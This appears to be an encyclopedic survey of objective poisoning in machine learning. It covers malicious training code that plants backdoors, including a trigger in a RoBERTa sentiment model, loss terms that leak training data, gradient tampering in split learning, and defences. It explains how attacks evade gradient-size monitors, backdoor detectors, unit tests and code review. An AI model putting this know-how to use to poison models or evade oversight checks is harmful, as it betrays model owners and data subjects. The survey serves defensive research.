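# Objective poisoning in machine learning, and its detection by gradient monitoring and training-behaviour profiling

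## What it means to poison a training objective

Objective poisoning is an attack in which the attacker changes the quantity that a machine-learning training run optimises, or the gradient that represents it, instead of editing individual stored examples. The model can learn something its owner did not intend even if the training set stays clean. The term is not settled, and researchers speak of code poisoning, loss-function manipulation, training hijacking or reward poisoning, depending on which part of the process the attacker has reached.

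### One training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, also called weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, and every step follows the same sequence. The training program draws a batch, a small group of examples together with their correct answers. The network produces a prediction for each example. A loss function compares the predictions with the correct answers and returns one number, the loss, which is larger the more wrong the predictions are. From the loss the program computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The optimizer then moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient. In the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update is

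θ_new = θ_old − γg

with θ for the parameters, g for the gradient and γ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Adam, another common optimizer, rescales the gradient before applying it. Nothing in either update depends on whether g came from the agreed loss or from some other one, and objective poisoning exploits exactly that.

### Backdoors and the measures of detection

Some attackers want to make a model useless, which is called an availability attack. Others want a model that works normally but also does something for the attacker. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that supports both the main task its owner wants and a hidden task chosen by the attacker. The model switches to the hidden task when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on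 Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving system that reads a stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit when the sign has a post-it note on it.

Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A successful backdoor combines a high attack success rate with a clean accuracy close to that of a model without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test on held-out data cannot reveal it, as Gao and colleagues point out.

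A detector that judges whole training runs can be evaluated by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked runs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. The two rates need to be read together, because a detector that flags every run scores 100% on both. Neither rate measures the damage an attack does. A detector might catch 95 of 100 attacked runs and miss the five in which the backdoor works best.

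### Where a foreign objective can enter

The most direct way to poison a training objective is to alter the code that computes the loss. An attacker who can do this, for instance through a shared software library, can make the code return a weighted sum of the main loss and a hidden loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that this attack, called code poisoning, can plant a backdoor without any access to the training data or the finished model.

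When training runs on machines that belong to different parties, one party can also change the gradient before it reaches the model. In federated learning, many clients compute updates on their own data and a server combines them, so a dishonest client can send any vector as its update. In split learning, a client holds the first layers of a network, and a server holds the later layers and returns gradients to the client. If the server sends gradients of its own objective instead, the attack is called training hijacking.

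The remaining entry point is a learned reward. In reinforcement learning, training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, and for language models that reward often comes from a separate model fitted to human preferences. An attacker who corrupts the reward model changes the objective of every training step that relies on it. Often the easiest way to corrupt it is to tamper with the stored preference judgements. This is ordinary data poisoning of the reward model, but it is objective poisoning of the model trained against the reward, because the attacker has changed how that model is scored and left its prompts alone.

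The foreign objective can be something other than wrong answers, such as higher energy use. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes sponge poisoning, in which the attacker modifies the objective for a subset of the training data so that the finished model uses denser internal activations and therefore consumes more energy each time it runs.

Published taxonomies classify these attacks differently, which makes the literature hard to search. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls, including training data, source code and the model itself. It classes malicious updates from federated clients as control of the model, so objective poisoning falls partly under source code and partly under the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) extends "data poisoning" to attackers who gain some control over the learning process, for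 example when an owner outsources training. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes poisoning attacks as nearly always modifying the training data and only sometimes controlling the training procedure, which also shows that research has focused more on data than on the procedure.

### Neighbouring problems

An attacker can skip training and edit the weights directly. Gao and colleagues describe attacks that induce hardware faults to flip individual bits in a deployed model's memory. Such an attack leaves no suspicious training step, so neither gradient monitoring nor a profile of honest training could catch it. It is also hard to tell from the finished model which method the attacker used. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) represents a backdoor as the parameter-by-parameter difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, and such a difference could come from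 poisoned examples, a poisoned loss or an edit to the weights.

Badly specified losses and reward hacking are not objective poisoning, because no outsider has replaced the objective. When a loss is badly specified, the code computes what the owner wrote, but the owner wrote the wrong thing. In reward hacking, the reward function works as written, and the model finds a way to score highly without doing the intended task.

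Accidental bugs are harder to classify. A programming error in the loss code can change the objective exactly as an attack would, and the two differ only in intent. Gradient-based detectors cannot measure intent, so a good one should flag both.

### Poisoned examples change the loss as well

The border with data poisoning is the least tidy. Suppose that a fraction α of the examples in a batch are poisoned. The average loss over the batch is then

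(1 − α) × (loss on clean examples) + α × (loss on poisoned examples)

which has the same form as the weighted sum that malicious loss code would return. The two attacks can produce the same gradient, and from it the same model. An effect on the objective cannot be what distinguishes them.

Data poisoning and attacks on the loss code or gradient differ in what the attacker can access. An auditor can tell them apart by recomputing the agreed loss on the recorded examples and comparing the resulting gradient with the one the optimizer received. The two gradients match after data poisoning, because the bad examples are in the record, but differ after an attack on the loss code or the gradient. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to training spread over many machines. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool,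 can verify that a worker's update is consistent with a dataset it committed to beforehand, without exposing the data. This blocks arbitrary gradients but does not protect against a dataset that was bad from the start.

An attacker's access also limits which gradients they can produce. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes these gradients as nested sets. An attacker who writes gradients directly can choose any vector of the right dimension, while one who supplies training examples is limited to vectors that some example induces. The set is smaller if the examples must be valid images, and smaller still if the attacker can change only the labels on existing images.

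For some time it was unclear whether data poisoning's smaller reach made it less harmful than gradient attacks. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that every gradient attack can be turned into data poisoning, but only for personalised federated learning with certain statistical guarantees. Researchers had established the equivalence for convex settings, where any minimum of the loss is a global one, and deep networks are not convex. Experiments on deep networks could not settle the question either, because they let gradient attackers intervene at every step, while data poisoners usually had to prepare everything in advance.

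*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) removed that inequality. Both of its attackers know the model's current weights and add poison to every batch, but neither can see the honest part of the batch. The data poisoner first computes the gradient that a gradient attacker would send. It then searches for images and labels whose gradient is as close to that one as possible, a technique borrowed from privacy attacks that reconstruct training images from gradients. The match is rarely perfect, because a 32-by-32-pixel image with three colour channels has only 3,072 values to vary, far fewer than a typical network has parameters.

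The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a small convolutional network that reached a best validation accuracy of about 67% without an attack. Gradient attacks were stronger than poisoned images. When the learner averaged all gradients, malicious gradients making up 1% of the batch cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, under both SGD and Adam. Poisoned images sometimes matched this under SGD, where three out of four runs diverged at the same 1%, but they failed to do so under Adam. Even with 20% of each batch poisoned, the best validation accuracy under Adam stayed above 61%, although the network needed between 17 and 34 passes through the data to reach its best instead of four.

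So data poisoning can do equally severe damage, but less reliably and under conditions that Bouaziz and colleagues call impractical for now. Few attackers can read a model's weights and insert new examples at every training step. The result is best read as a worst case for data poisoning.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models on poisoned images using Multi-Krum, a rule that discards the gradients furthest from the rest. One set of images imitated gradient ascent, which updates the model to increase its loss. At 1% contamination, the rule discarded all of them. Another set imitated "Little is Enough", an attack that shifts the average honest gradient by a calculated multiple of its natural spread, and 92% of those got through. Multi-Krum filters on the gradients alone, so it would have treated the same gradients no differently if malicious loss code had produced them.

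An attacker can do harm by changing only the labels. In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiments, the attacker computed at each round which label flips would turn the combined gradient furthest from the direction it would take without the attack. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable, and the flips passed typical tests on the size of the gradient. This attacker too could read the model's parameters throughout training.

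Theory also distinguishes poisoned data from arbitrary gradients. Boudou and colleagues consider n workers, of whom f misbehave, and ask how sensitive the trained model is to a change in one honest training example. High sensitivity tends to mean worse performance on new data. With convex losses and a particular robust rule for combining gradients, poisoned data adds a term of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. Arbitrary gradients add at least a term of order √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third or more of the workers misbehave. If seven of 15 workers misbehave, the terms are about 0.9 and 2.6, ignoring constants. The gap arises because a data poisoner's gradients must still be gradients of a smooth loss, and because it must fix its dataset before training starts, whereas an attacker who writes gradients can react to what honest workers send. Whether the gap grows in the same way when fewer than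 a third misbehave remains open.

The gap between attackers who can send arbitrary gradients and those who can only poison data disappears for optimisation, meaning how well training minimises the loss on the honest data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods designed to withstand arbitrary gradients are also optimal, in a precise sense, against data poisoning. By this measure, a defender who prepares for arbitrary gradients loses nothing if the attacker can only poison data.

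### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter t is enough to show what a hidden loss does to training. Let the main loss be (t − 1)², which is smallest at t = 1, and the hidden loss (t − 3)², which is smallest at t = 3. The attacker gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that training minimises

0.8(t − 1)² + 0.2(t − 3)²

The gradient of this sum is 1.6(t − 1) + 0.4(t − 3), or 2t − 2.8, while the clean gradient is 2t − 2. The sum's gradient is zero at t = 1.4, so the attack has moved the minimum from 1 to 1.4.

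| t | Clean gradient | Poisoned gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

At t = 0, both gradients are negative and push t upwards, so a test that checked only their direction would not detect the poisoning. At t = 1, the clean run has reached its minimum and its gradient is zero, while the poisoned run still has a gradient of −0.8 and keeps moving. Between t = 1 and t = 1.4, the two gradients point in opposite directions.

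The difference between the columns is −0.8 in every row. The attack is equally strong throughout training, while the size of the clean gradient changes. This suggests that a foreign objective should be easiest to see late in training, when the main task no longer produces large gradients. The loss is also a clue, because the poisoned run levels off at 0.64 and a clean run would reach zero. But the owner of a real model seldom knows what its final loss should be or has the clean gradient for comparison. Real gradients also vary from batch to batch, which can hide a small constant shift.

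The example is misleading because its two tasks always conflict. A single parameter cannot be 1 and 3 at once, and at t = 1.4 neither task is satisfied. If the model has a second parameter s and the hidden loss is (s − 3)², training can reach t = 1 and s = 3, where both losses are zero. The model then performs the main task perfectly, and no gradient remains to detect at the end of training.

Large networks are closer to this second case. They have spare parameters, and a trigger marks out a small set of inputs on which the model can behave differently without changing much elsewhere. Some conflict remains because the two tasks require different answers on those inputs. But *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonal gradients, which are at right angles to each other, as a key characteristic of backdoor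 attacks. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that in ordinary supervised training with a distinct enough trigger, a model learns the hidden task from the poisoned examples largely independently of the main task, which it learns from the clean ones.

With two parameters, the attack may be easiest to detect early in training. At t = 0 and s = 0, with the same weights as before, the clean gradient is (−2, 0) and the poisoned one is (−1.6, −1.2). Both have length 2, so a test of gradient size would miss the attack, while a test of direction would detect a difference of about 37 degrees. The hidden gradient shrinks to zero as training approaches t = 1 and s = 3.

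Measurements on real backdoors mostly support inspecting early in training, though these backdoors came from poisoned examples, not poisoned loss code. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks, and in every case the loss fell much faster on the backdoor examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that with BadNets, an early attack that stamps a fixed pattern on images, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned examples than on clean ones, yet the model still learned the backdoor well. An attacker who controls the loss code can also choose when the attack is active, for instance by adding the hidden loss only once the main loss has dropped below a threshold. A monitor that inspects only one part of training would miss an attack that is active only in another.

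## Malicious code that adds a second task to the loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called their 2020 code-poisoning attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. Several later attacks use poisoned training code to steal training data, an idea that dates from 2017. The blind backdoor remains the clearest case of objective poisoning, because it leaves the owner's stored data, optimizer and model architecture unchanged.

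### What a blind attacker knows

Few organisations write all of their own training code. A typical codebase for face identification or language processing combines open-source projects with dozens of contributors, modules from commercial vendors and in-house code, and an attacker may be able to alter any of them. The blind attacker changes only the loss computation, leaving the learning rate and the formula that compares predictions with labels as they were.

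When writing the malicious code, the attacker knows the general task, such as classifying photographs, and the kinds of network people use for it. The attacker does not know the training examples or settings, and cannot correct the code later. But the code can adjust to the actual training run, because it handles the real batch, labels and model every time it runs.

The code cannot access the optimizer or update the model directly. It influences the model only through the loss it returns.

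### The combined loss

For each batch, the malicious code first computes the main loss in the usual way. It then copies the examples, adds the trigger to the copies and replaces their labels with the attacker's. Running the model on these copies gives a hidden loss. The code returns a weighted sum:

α₀ × (main loss) + α₁ × (hidden loss) + α₂ × (evasion loss)

The weights are never negative and add up to one. The triggered copies exist only in memory, so someone inspecting the stored dataset would find nothing wrong.

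The evasion loss is optional and trains the model to pass a particular backdoor detector. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same answer for every image, because a very small patch suggests a trigger. The evasion loss runs the same search during training and trains the model to answer correctly on the patched images, so that a later search finds only large patches. On an ImageNet model, this reduced main-task accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A similar term against SentiNet, which detects image regions that dominate the model's decision, reduced it by 0.3 points.

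An attacker who runs the training can try several sets of weights for the losses and keep the best, but a blind attacker would have to choose them in advance. If the hidden loss has too little weight, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it has too much, the main task suffers and the owner may discard the model. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and it can shift during training because the losses fall at different speeds. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code compute the weights as the model trains.

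### How the code sets the weights

They used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 for problems with several objectives. The algorithm searches for a step that lowers every loss at once.

Take two tasks, with g₁ the gradient of the main loss and g₂ the gradient of the hidden loss. Any weighting of the two losses produces a combined gradient

d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂

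with α between 0 and 1. The algorithm chooses the α that makes d as short as possible. The squared length of d is

‖d‖² = α²‖g₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)(g₁·g₂) + (1 − α)²‖g₂‖²

where g₁·g₂ is the inner product of the two gradients. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the code uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose that the main loss has gradient g₁ = (1, 0) and the hidden loss has gradient g₂ = (0, 2). Then g₂ − g₁ = (−1, 2), its inner product with g₂ is 4, and its squared length is 5. The main loss gets a weight of 4/5 = 0.8 and the hidden loss gets 0.2, so the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4).

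The inner product of d with a task's gradient measures how fast that task's loss falls when the optimizer takes a small step against d. Here it is 0.8 for both tasks, so both losses fall at the same rate. The two products are equal because the shortest d is perpendicular to the line through g₁ and g₂, so every point on that line has the same inner product with d. Equal weights would have given d = (0.5, 1), with inner products of 0.5 and 2, and the hidden loss would have fallen four times as fast as the main one.

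The method stops making progress when no step can lower both losses. If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 0), for example, the shortest combination is zero. The same limit would defeat the attack in the previous section's one-parameter example, which has a main loss of (t − 1)² and a hidden loss of (t − 3)². Starting from t = 0, the algorithm would put all the weight on the main loss, whose gradient is the shorter of the two, until training reached t = 1 and stopped. The model would have learned the main task perfectly but not the hidden one, whose loss would still be 4. The attack works on large networks because they usually have enough spare parameters to learn both tasks.

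The shortest combination cannot be longer than g₁, the gradient that honest code would have produced on the same batch, because α = 1 is always an option. In the example, its length is about 0.89, compared with 1 for the honest gradient and about 1.12 for the combination with equal weights. A monitor that only flags unusually large gradients would therefore miss the attack, as long as the code recalculates the weights for every batch.

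There is no such simple formula for three losses, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the task whose loss the current combination lowers least.

### What the experiments found

The largest experiments trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The hidden task was to label any image containing the trigger as a hen. In one experiment, the network trained from scratch for 90 passes through the data, and the malicious code stayed inactive until the main loss fell below 2. In the others, a network already trained on ImageNet trained for five more passes with the attack active throughout.

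| Main task | Trigger | Main accuracy, clean → backdoored | Hidden-task accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | Single pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | Toy figure in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
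| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% (multiplying) |
| Counting faces | Single pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Rating film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

A trigger can also be a physical object, such as the toy figure. During training, the code drew the toy as green and yellow rectangles. The researchers then tested the model on photographs they had taken of the real toy in a zoo.

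The other experiments tested more complicated hidden tasks. The "calculator" was a small network that read two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them, so a picture of 73 produced 10 or 21. The network got the sum right 95.17% of the time and the product 95.47%. A clean network scored about 10% on sums, because the digits of a single-digit number such as 04 add up to the number itself.

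In the face experiment, the main task was to count the people in a photograph. With one pixel switched off, the model instead reported which of four chosen people was present, if any. It did this with 62% accuracy, far above the clean model's 4% but too low to be reliable. This attack needed more information than the others, because computing the hidden loss required the identities of the people in each training photograph. The code could get these only from the image's metadata or by running its own face classifier.

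The sentiment experiment trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 10,000 film reviews. The code replaced part of a review with the name of the director Ed Wood and labelled the result positive. The finished model then gave a positive rating to reviews that mentioned him, whoever wrote them, so the attacker did not have to tamper with any input. The clean model already scored 53% on this task, presumably because about half of the reviews were positive.

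Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared adaptive and fixed weights on the calculator task. Fixed weights of one third for each of the three losses gave a main accuracy of 94.48%, against 96.04% with adaptive weights and 95.76% for a clean model. The paper's text reports an advantage of 3% or more for adaptive weights, but its table shows about 1.6 points. The fixed weights also produced working backdoors, with 93.13% accuracy on sums and 94.03% on products. These results only weakly support the claim that a blind attacker needs adaptive weights. Poorly chosen fixed weights might do much worse on a harder task such as ImageNet, but the comparison covers only equal weights on a small network.

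### Loss terms that store private data

A second task in the loss can also make a model leak its training data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that trains on sensitive data with someone else's code. The code runs on an isolated machine, so it cannot send the data anywhere. But the finished model leaves the machine, and the attacker can later read its parameters. The code therefore has to write the data into the parameters without harming the model's performance.

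Many training programs add to the loss a penalty that depends only on the model's parameters. A common one, proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, discourages large values and helps the model work on new data. Song and colleagues designed malicious terms that look like such penalties.

One of them makes the parameters correlate with the secret. The code takes a vector s with one secret value per parameter, for instance the brightness of successive pixels in the training images, and adds

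−λ × |correlation between θ and s|

to the loss. The constant λ sets the strength of the term. As training lowers the loss, the parameters come to rise and fall with the pixel values, and the attacker recovers the images by rescaling the parameters to the usual brightness range of 0 to 255.

Another term stores one bit of the secret in the sign of each parameter. Here every sᵢ is 1 or −1, and with n parameters the code adds

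(λ/n) × Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

A parameter that should be positive adds 0.3 to the sum if it equals −0.3, and nothing if it equals +0.3. A pixel takes eight bits, so this method stores only an eighth as many images, but it usually reproduces them more accurately.

| Model | Method | Images stored | Average error per pixel (0–255) | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correlation | 455 | 29.9 | −1.80 points |
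| CIFAR-10 | Signs | 56 | 3.52 | −0.58 points |
| FaceScrub, gender | Correlation | 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 points |
| FaceScrub, gender | Signs | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 points |
| FaceScrub, identity | Correlation | 200 | 38.6 | −1.44 points |
| FaceScrub, identity | Signs | 25 | 7.46 | −2.63 points |

FaceScrub is a collection of photographs of faces. The attack reduced accuracy only slightly when the model had two classes to tell apart, and more when it had to recognise hundreds of people. It also worked on text, in a classifier of newsgroup posts that stored the first 100 words of about 1,300 documents. The attacker recovered about 80% of the words, and accuracy fell by 0.16 points.

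The gradient of these storage terms depends only on the parameters and the secret, so at any given point in training it is the same for every batch, whereas the gradient of a blind backdoor's hidden loss varies with the examples in the batch. This consistency would make the storage terms easier to separate from the noise, but legitimate penalties have the same property, so an auditor would have to know exactly which penalty the owner had agreed to.

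In the paper's most striking result, a text classifier leaked 70% of its training corpus. The code trained the model normally and then overwrote the least significant bits of its parameters, without adding a term to the loss. Another attack needed no access to the parameters. It added made-up inputs to the training data, with labels that encoded the secret, and the attacker later recovered the secret by querying the model with the same inputs.

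### Later attacks through training code

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, moved the idea of made-up inputs into the loss code. Their goal was membership inference, or finding out whether a particular record was in the training set. Revealing this alone can be harmful, for instance if the training set contains only patients with a certain disease.

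For each training image, the malicious code computes a hash, a number in practice unique to that image, and uses it as the seed for an image of random noise. It then adds the model's loss on the noise image to the main loss. Noise has no features to learn from, so the model can only memorise it. To check whether someone's scan was in the training set, the attacker generates the scan's noise image and queries the model with it. A confident correct answer means the model trained on the noise, and therefore on the scan.

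The first version worked only moderately well. It identified about 52% of training members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and it raised the model's test error by about a sixth. The cause was batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread in the current batch. The noise images distorted those statistics for the real images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had solved a related problem by adding the trigger to only part of each batch. Chen and Pattabiraman instead gave the noise images their own normalisation layers, so their full attack changes the model's architecture as well as its loss.

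With that change, the attack identified more than 99% of training members at the same false-alarm rate, across five image datasets with 12,500 training images each. Accuracy fell by 0.77 points on average. A standard privacy audit, which queries the model with the original images, identified 12.9% of members in the poisoned models and 13.0% in clean ones. In a network without normalisation layers, the attack identified only about 48%.

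Two countermeasures worked, but each had a drawback. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, cut the attack's success to under 5% in one setting, but accuracy fell by 14%. Changing an image slightly before querying the model also defeats the attack, because the hash no longer matches, but only if the attacker does not have the exact original.

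Federated learning gives malicious code another way to leak data, since clients regularly send model updates to the server. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a dishonest server supplies the training code. The code trains a secret second model that shares parameters with the real one and memorises the client's images. A single attack recovered nearly 512 small CIFAR images, or nearly 64 larger ones from ImageNet or CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

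More recent attacks extend the threat beyond added loss terms. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on organisations that adapt a language model to their own documents on their own machines. Earlier attacks of this kind planted traps in the downloaded weights and struggled to capture passwords and access keys, which tend to look random. The 2026 attack puts all of its logic in the model's code, which searches for such secrets during training and makes the model reproduce them when the attacker supplies a trigger.

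GradLock, an attack that Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) present in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, changes the gradient rather than the loss. Before training starts, its code writes scaled-down training images into some of the model's last-layer weights. It then sets the gradient to zero at those positions, so training never overwrites them. The rest of the network learns to compensate for the fixed values. The attacker recovered 100 images almost perfectly. The images stayed recognisable after the researchers compressed the model or removed 30% of its parameters, whereas data stored in the least significant bits did not survive such treatment.

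### Whether code review would catch it

All of these attacks depend on source code that a reviewer could in principle read. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which studies attacks through pre-trained weights, rules out changes to the model's architecture because code changes are "much more likely to be detected". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov agree that inspection can find backdoors like theirs. They wrote that manual review was then the only defence against malicious changes to open-source frameworks, because the existing automated tests were rudimentary. They urged developers to review every change carefully and to design tests that look for backdoor code.

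The researchers examined the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories at the time, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The tests checked the shape of the loss (its dimensions) but not its value. The researchers wrote the sentiment attack as a change to transformers, and it passed all of the repository's unit tests. Checking values is difficult because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, add that the malicious loss is designed to preserve normal training, so it is likely to pass tests of normal behaviour.

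A stricter test could compare the loss on a small fixed batch with a known correct value. This would catch code that always adds a hidden term, but not code that waits for the main loss to fall below a threshold, as in the experiment that trained an ImageNet model from scratch. A short test on an untrained model would never reach that threshold. The repositories' tests may have improved since 2020. Gong and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2024, but they relied on earlier research and did not report a new check.

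The remaining defence is human review. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a 2022 survey in which more than 64% of participants admitted to using external code without inspecting it. Kim and colleagues gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition project that contained GradLock. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part using a code-review tool based on a language model. The paper's abstract gives the share who failed to detect it as 93.3%, which does not match these figures. The students knew little about deep learning, and nobody had asked them to look for an attack. The study shows that people who do not expect malicious code seldom look for it, but it does not measure how often an experienced reviewer would miss it.

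An experienced reviewer would have a good chance of spotting the blind backdoor in its original form, because an ordinary loss function does not need to alter its inputs, compute separate gradients and solve an optimisation problem to set its own weights. A version with fixed weights would need less code and look less odd, and the calculator experiment suggests that it might work nearly as well. It is harder to say whether a reviewer would catch the storage terms of Song and colleagues. The penalty is a single line that resembles a normal one, but the code must also turn training data into the vector s somewhere, and a reviewer who traced s back to its source would see the problem.

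Chen and Pattabiraman write that, to their knowledge, no study of code poisoning has carried out its attack in the real world, partly because doing so could harm users. How well code review works against a poisoned loss is therefore unknown.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe flaws in TensorFlow's build system that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases. They also describe an actual attack from late 2022, when someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. Preview versions of PyTorch depended on a legitimate package of the same name from another index, and the installer gave priority to the public one. The fake package stole usernames, system settings and files from users' home directories. It did not alter any loss, but it reached machines that people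 use for training, and a review of PyTorch's own source code would not have found the malicious code, which was in the separate package.

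## Attackers who control the gradient

An attacker who alters the gradient before it reaches the optimizer can change what a model learns without editing the loss code. The attacker may have this opportunity if the gradient crosses a network connection or passes through software that the model's owner did not write. Split learning gives the clearest examples, because one party receives all of its gradients from another.

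### How split learning divides a network

Split learning lets organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals, train a model together while a server does most of the computing. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes the basic arrangement. Each organisation, or client, runs a batch of private examples x through the model's first layers, f, and sends the outputs z = f(x) and the labels to the server. The server runs z through the remaining layers, computes the loss and updates those layers. It then returns the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which the client uses to update f. Clients take turns, and each passes the updated f to the next.

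Clients can also keep their labels private. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) calls this version label-protected. The client holds the last few layers as well as the first, so it computes the loss itself and sends a gradient to the server. The server backpropagates it through the middle layers and returns a gradient for the client's first layers.

In both versions the client's first layers depend on a vector v that comes from the server. By the chain rule, the gradient for the client's parameters is

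Jᵀv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to those parameters. The client can work out J from its own layers but has to take v on trust. Suppose that the client has a single parameter w and computes z = wx. With x = 2, the gradient for w is 2v. If the server sends v = 0.5, the client lowers w, and if it sends v = −0.5, the client raises w. To find out which value was right, the client would need the server's layers.

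*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), which presents a detector for dishonest servers, states that the server fully determines what a client learns. This is nearly true, but J limits the server to updates that correspond to some change in the outputs, and a client can add its own loss term.

### The feature-space hijacking attack

Pasquini and colleagues used this control to steal training data. Their malicious server reconstructs the client's private inputs from the outputs z. The attack works without knowledge of the client's architecture, weights or even task, but it requires an unlabelled public dataset of the same kind as the private one. If the clients train on faces, for example, the server needs other photographs of faces, though the two datasets need not share any images.

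The server drops the agreed task and trains three networks of its own. A pilot network f̃ turns an input into a vector the same size as z, and a decoder f̃⁻¹ turns that vector back into an input. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector came from the pilot network rather than the client.

Whenever a client sends a batch, the server first trains the pilot and the decoder on public data to minimise

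d(f̃⁻¹(f̃(X_pub)), X_pub)

where d is the mean squared error. Together the two networks form an autoencoder, a model that encodes its input and then restores it.

The server also trains the discriminator, by minimising

log(1 − D(f̃(X_pub))) + log D(f(X_priv))

This loss falls as D gives the pilot's outputs a probability near 1 and the client's outputs a probability near 0.

Finally, the server computes the gradient that it will send to the client. In place of the agreed loss it uses

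log(1 − D(f(X_priv)))

If D gives the client's output a probability of 0.2, this loss is log 0.8, or about −0.22. At a probability of 0.9 it is log 0.1, or about −2.30. The client's layers follow the gradient of this loss and learn to produce outputs that D wrongly classifies as the pilot's. The client and D are trained against each other, as the generator and discriminator are in a generative adversarial network. The experiments used the Wasserstein loss, a variant of these losses that made training more stable.

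After enough rounds the client's outputs cover the same region as the pilot's. The server already has a decoder for that region, so it applies the decoder to whatever the client sends:

f̃⁻¹(f(x)) ≈ x

The losses alone do not guarantee this, because they make the two sets of outputs look alike as a whole without forcing f and f̃ to give the same output for the same input. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the pilot outputs x. If the client outputs −x, the discriminator cannot distinguish its outputs from the pilot's, but the decoder returns every number with the wrong sign. Penalising the distance between f(x) and f̃(x) directly would work better, but the server has no access to the private x. The evidence that the attack recovers the right images is therefore experimental.

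In the experiments, the server's reconstructions became accurate within about 1,000 rounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), 2,000 on Omniglot (handwritten characters) and 3,000 on CelebA (celebrity faces). Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. The server could also attack CelebA using a public dataset of more varied faces. The attack still worked with the datasets swapped, and the server reconstructed pictures of infants after learning only from celebrity photographs. When the researchers removed one digit from the public MNIST data, the server could still reconstruct it, with a clearly larger error only for zero.

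A server can infer a single fact about each example by replacing the decoder with a classifier. The pilot then learns outputs that separate, for instance, men from women, and the client's layers learn to match those outputs. This version of the attack inferred gender from private face images with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction needed.

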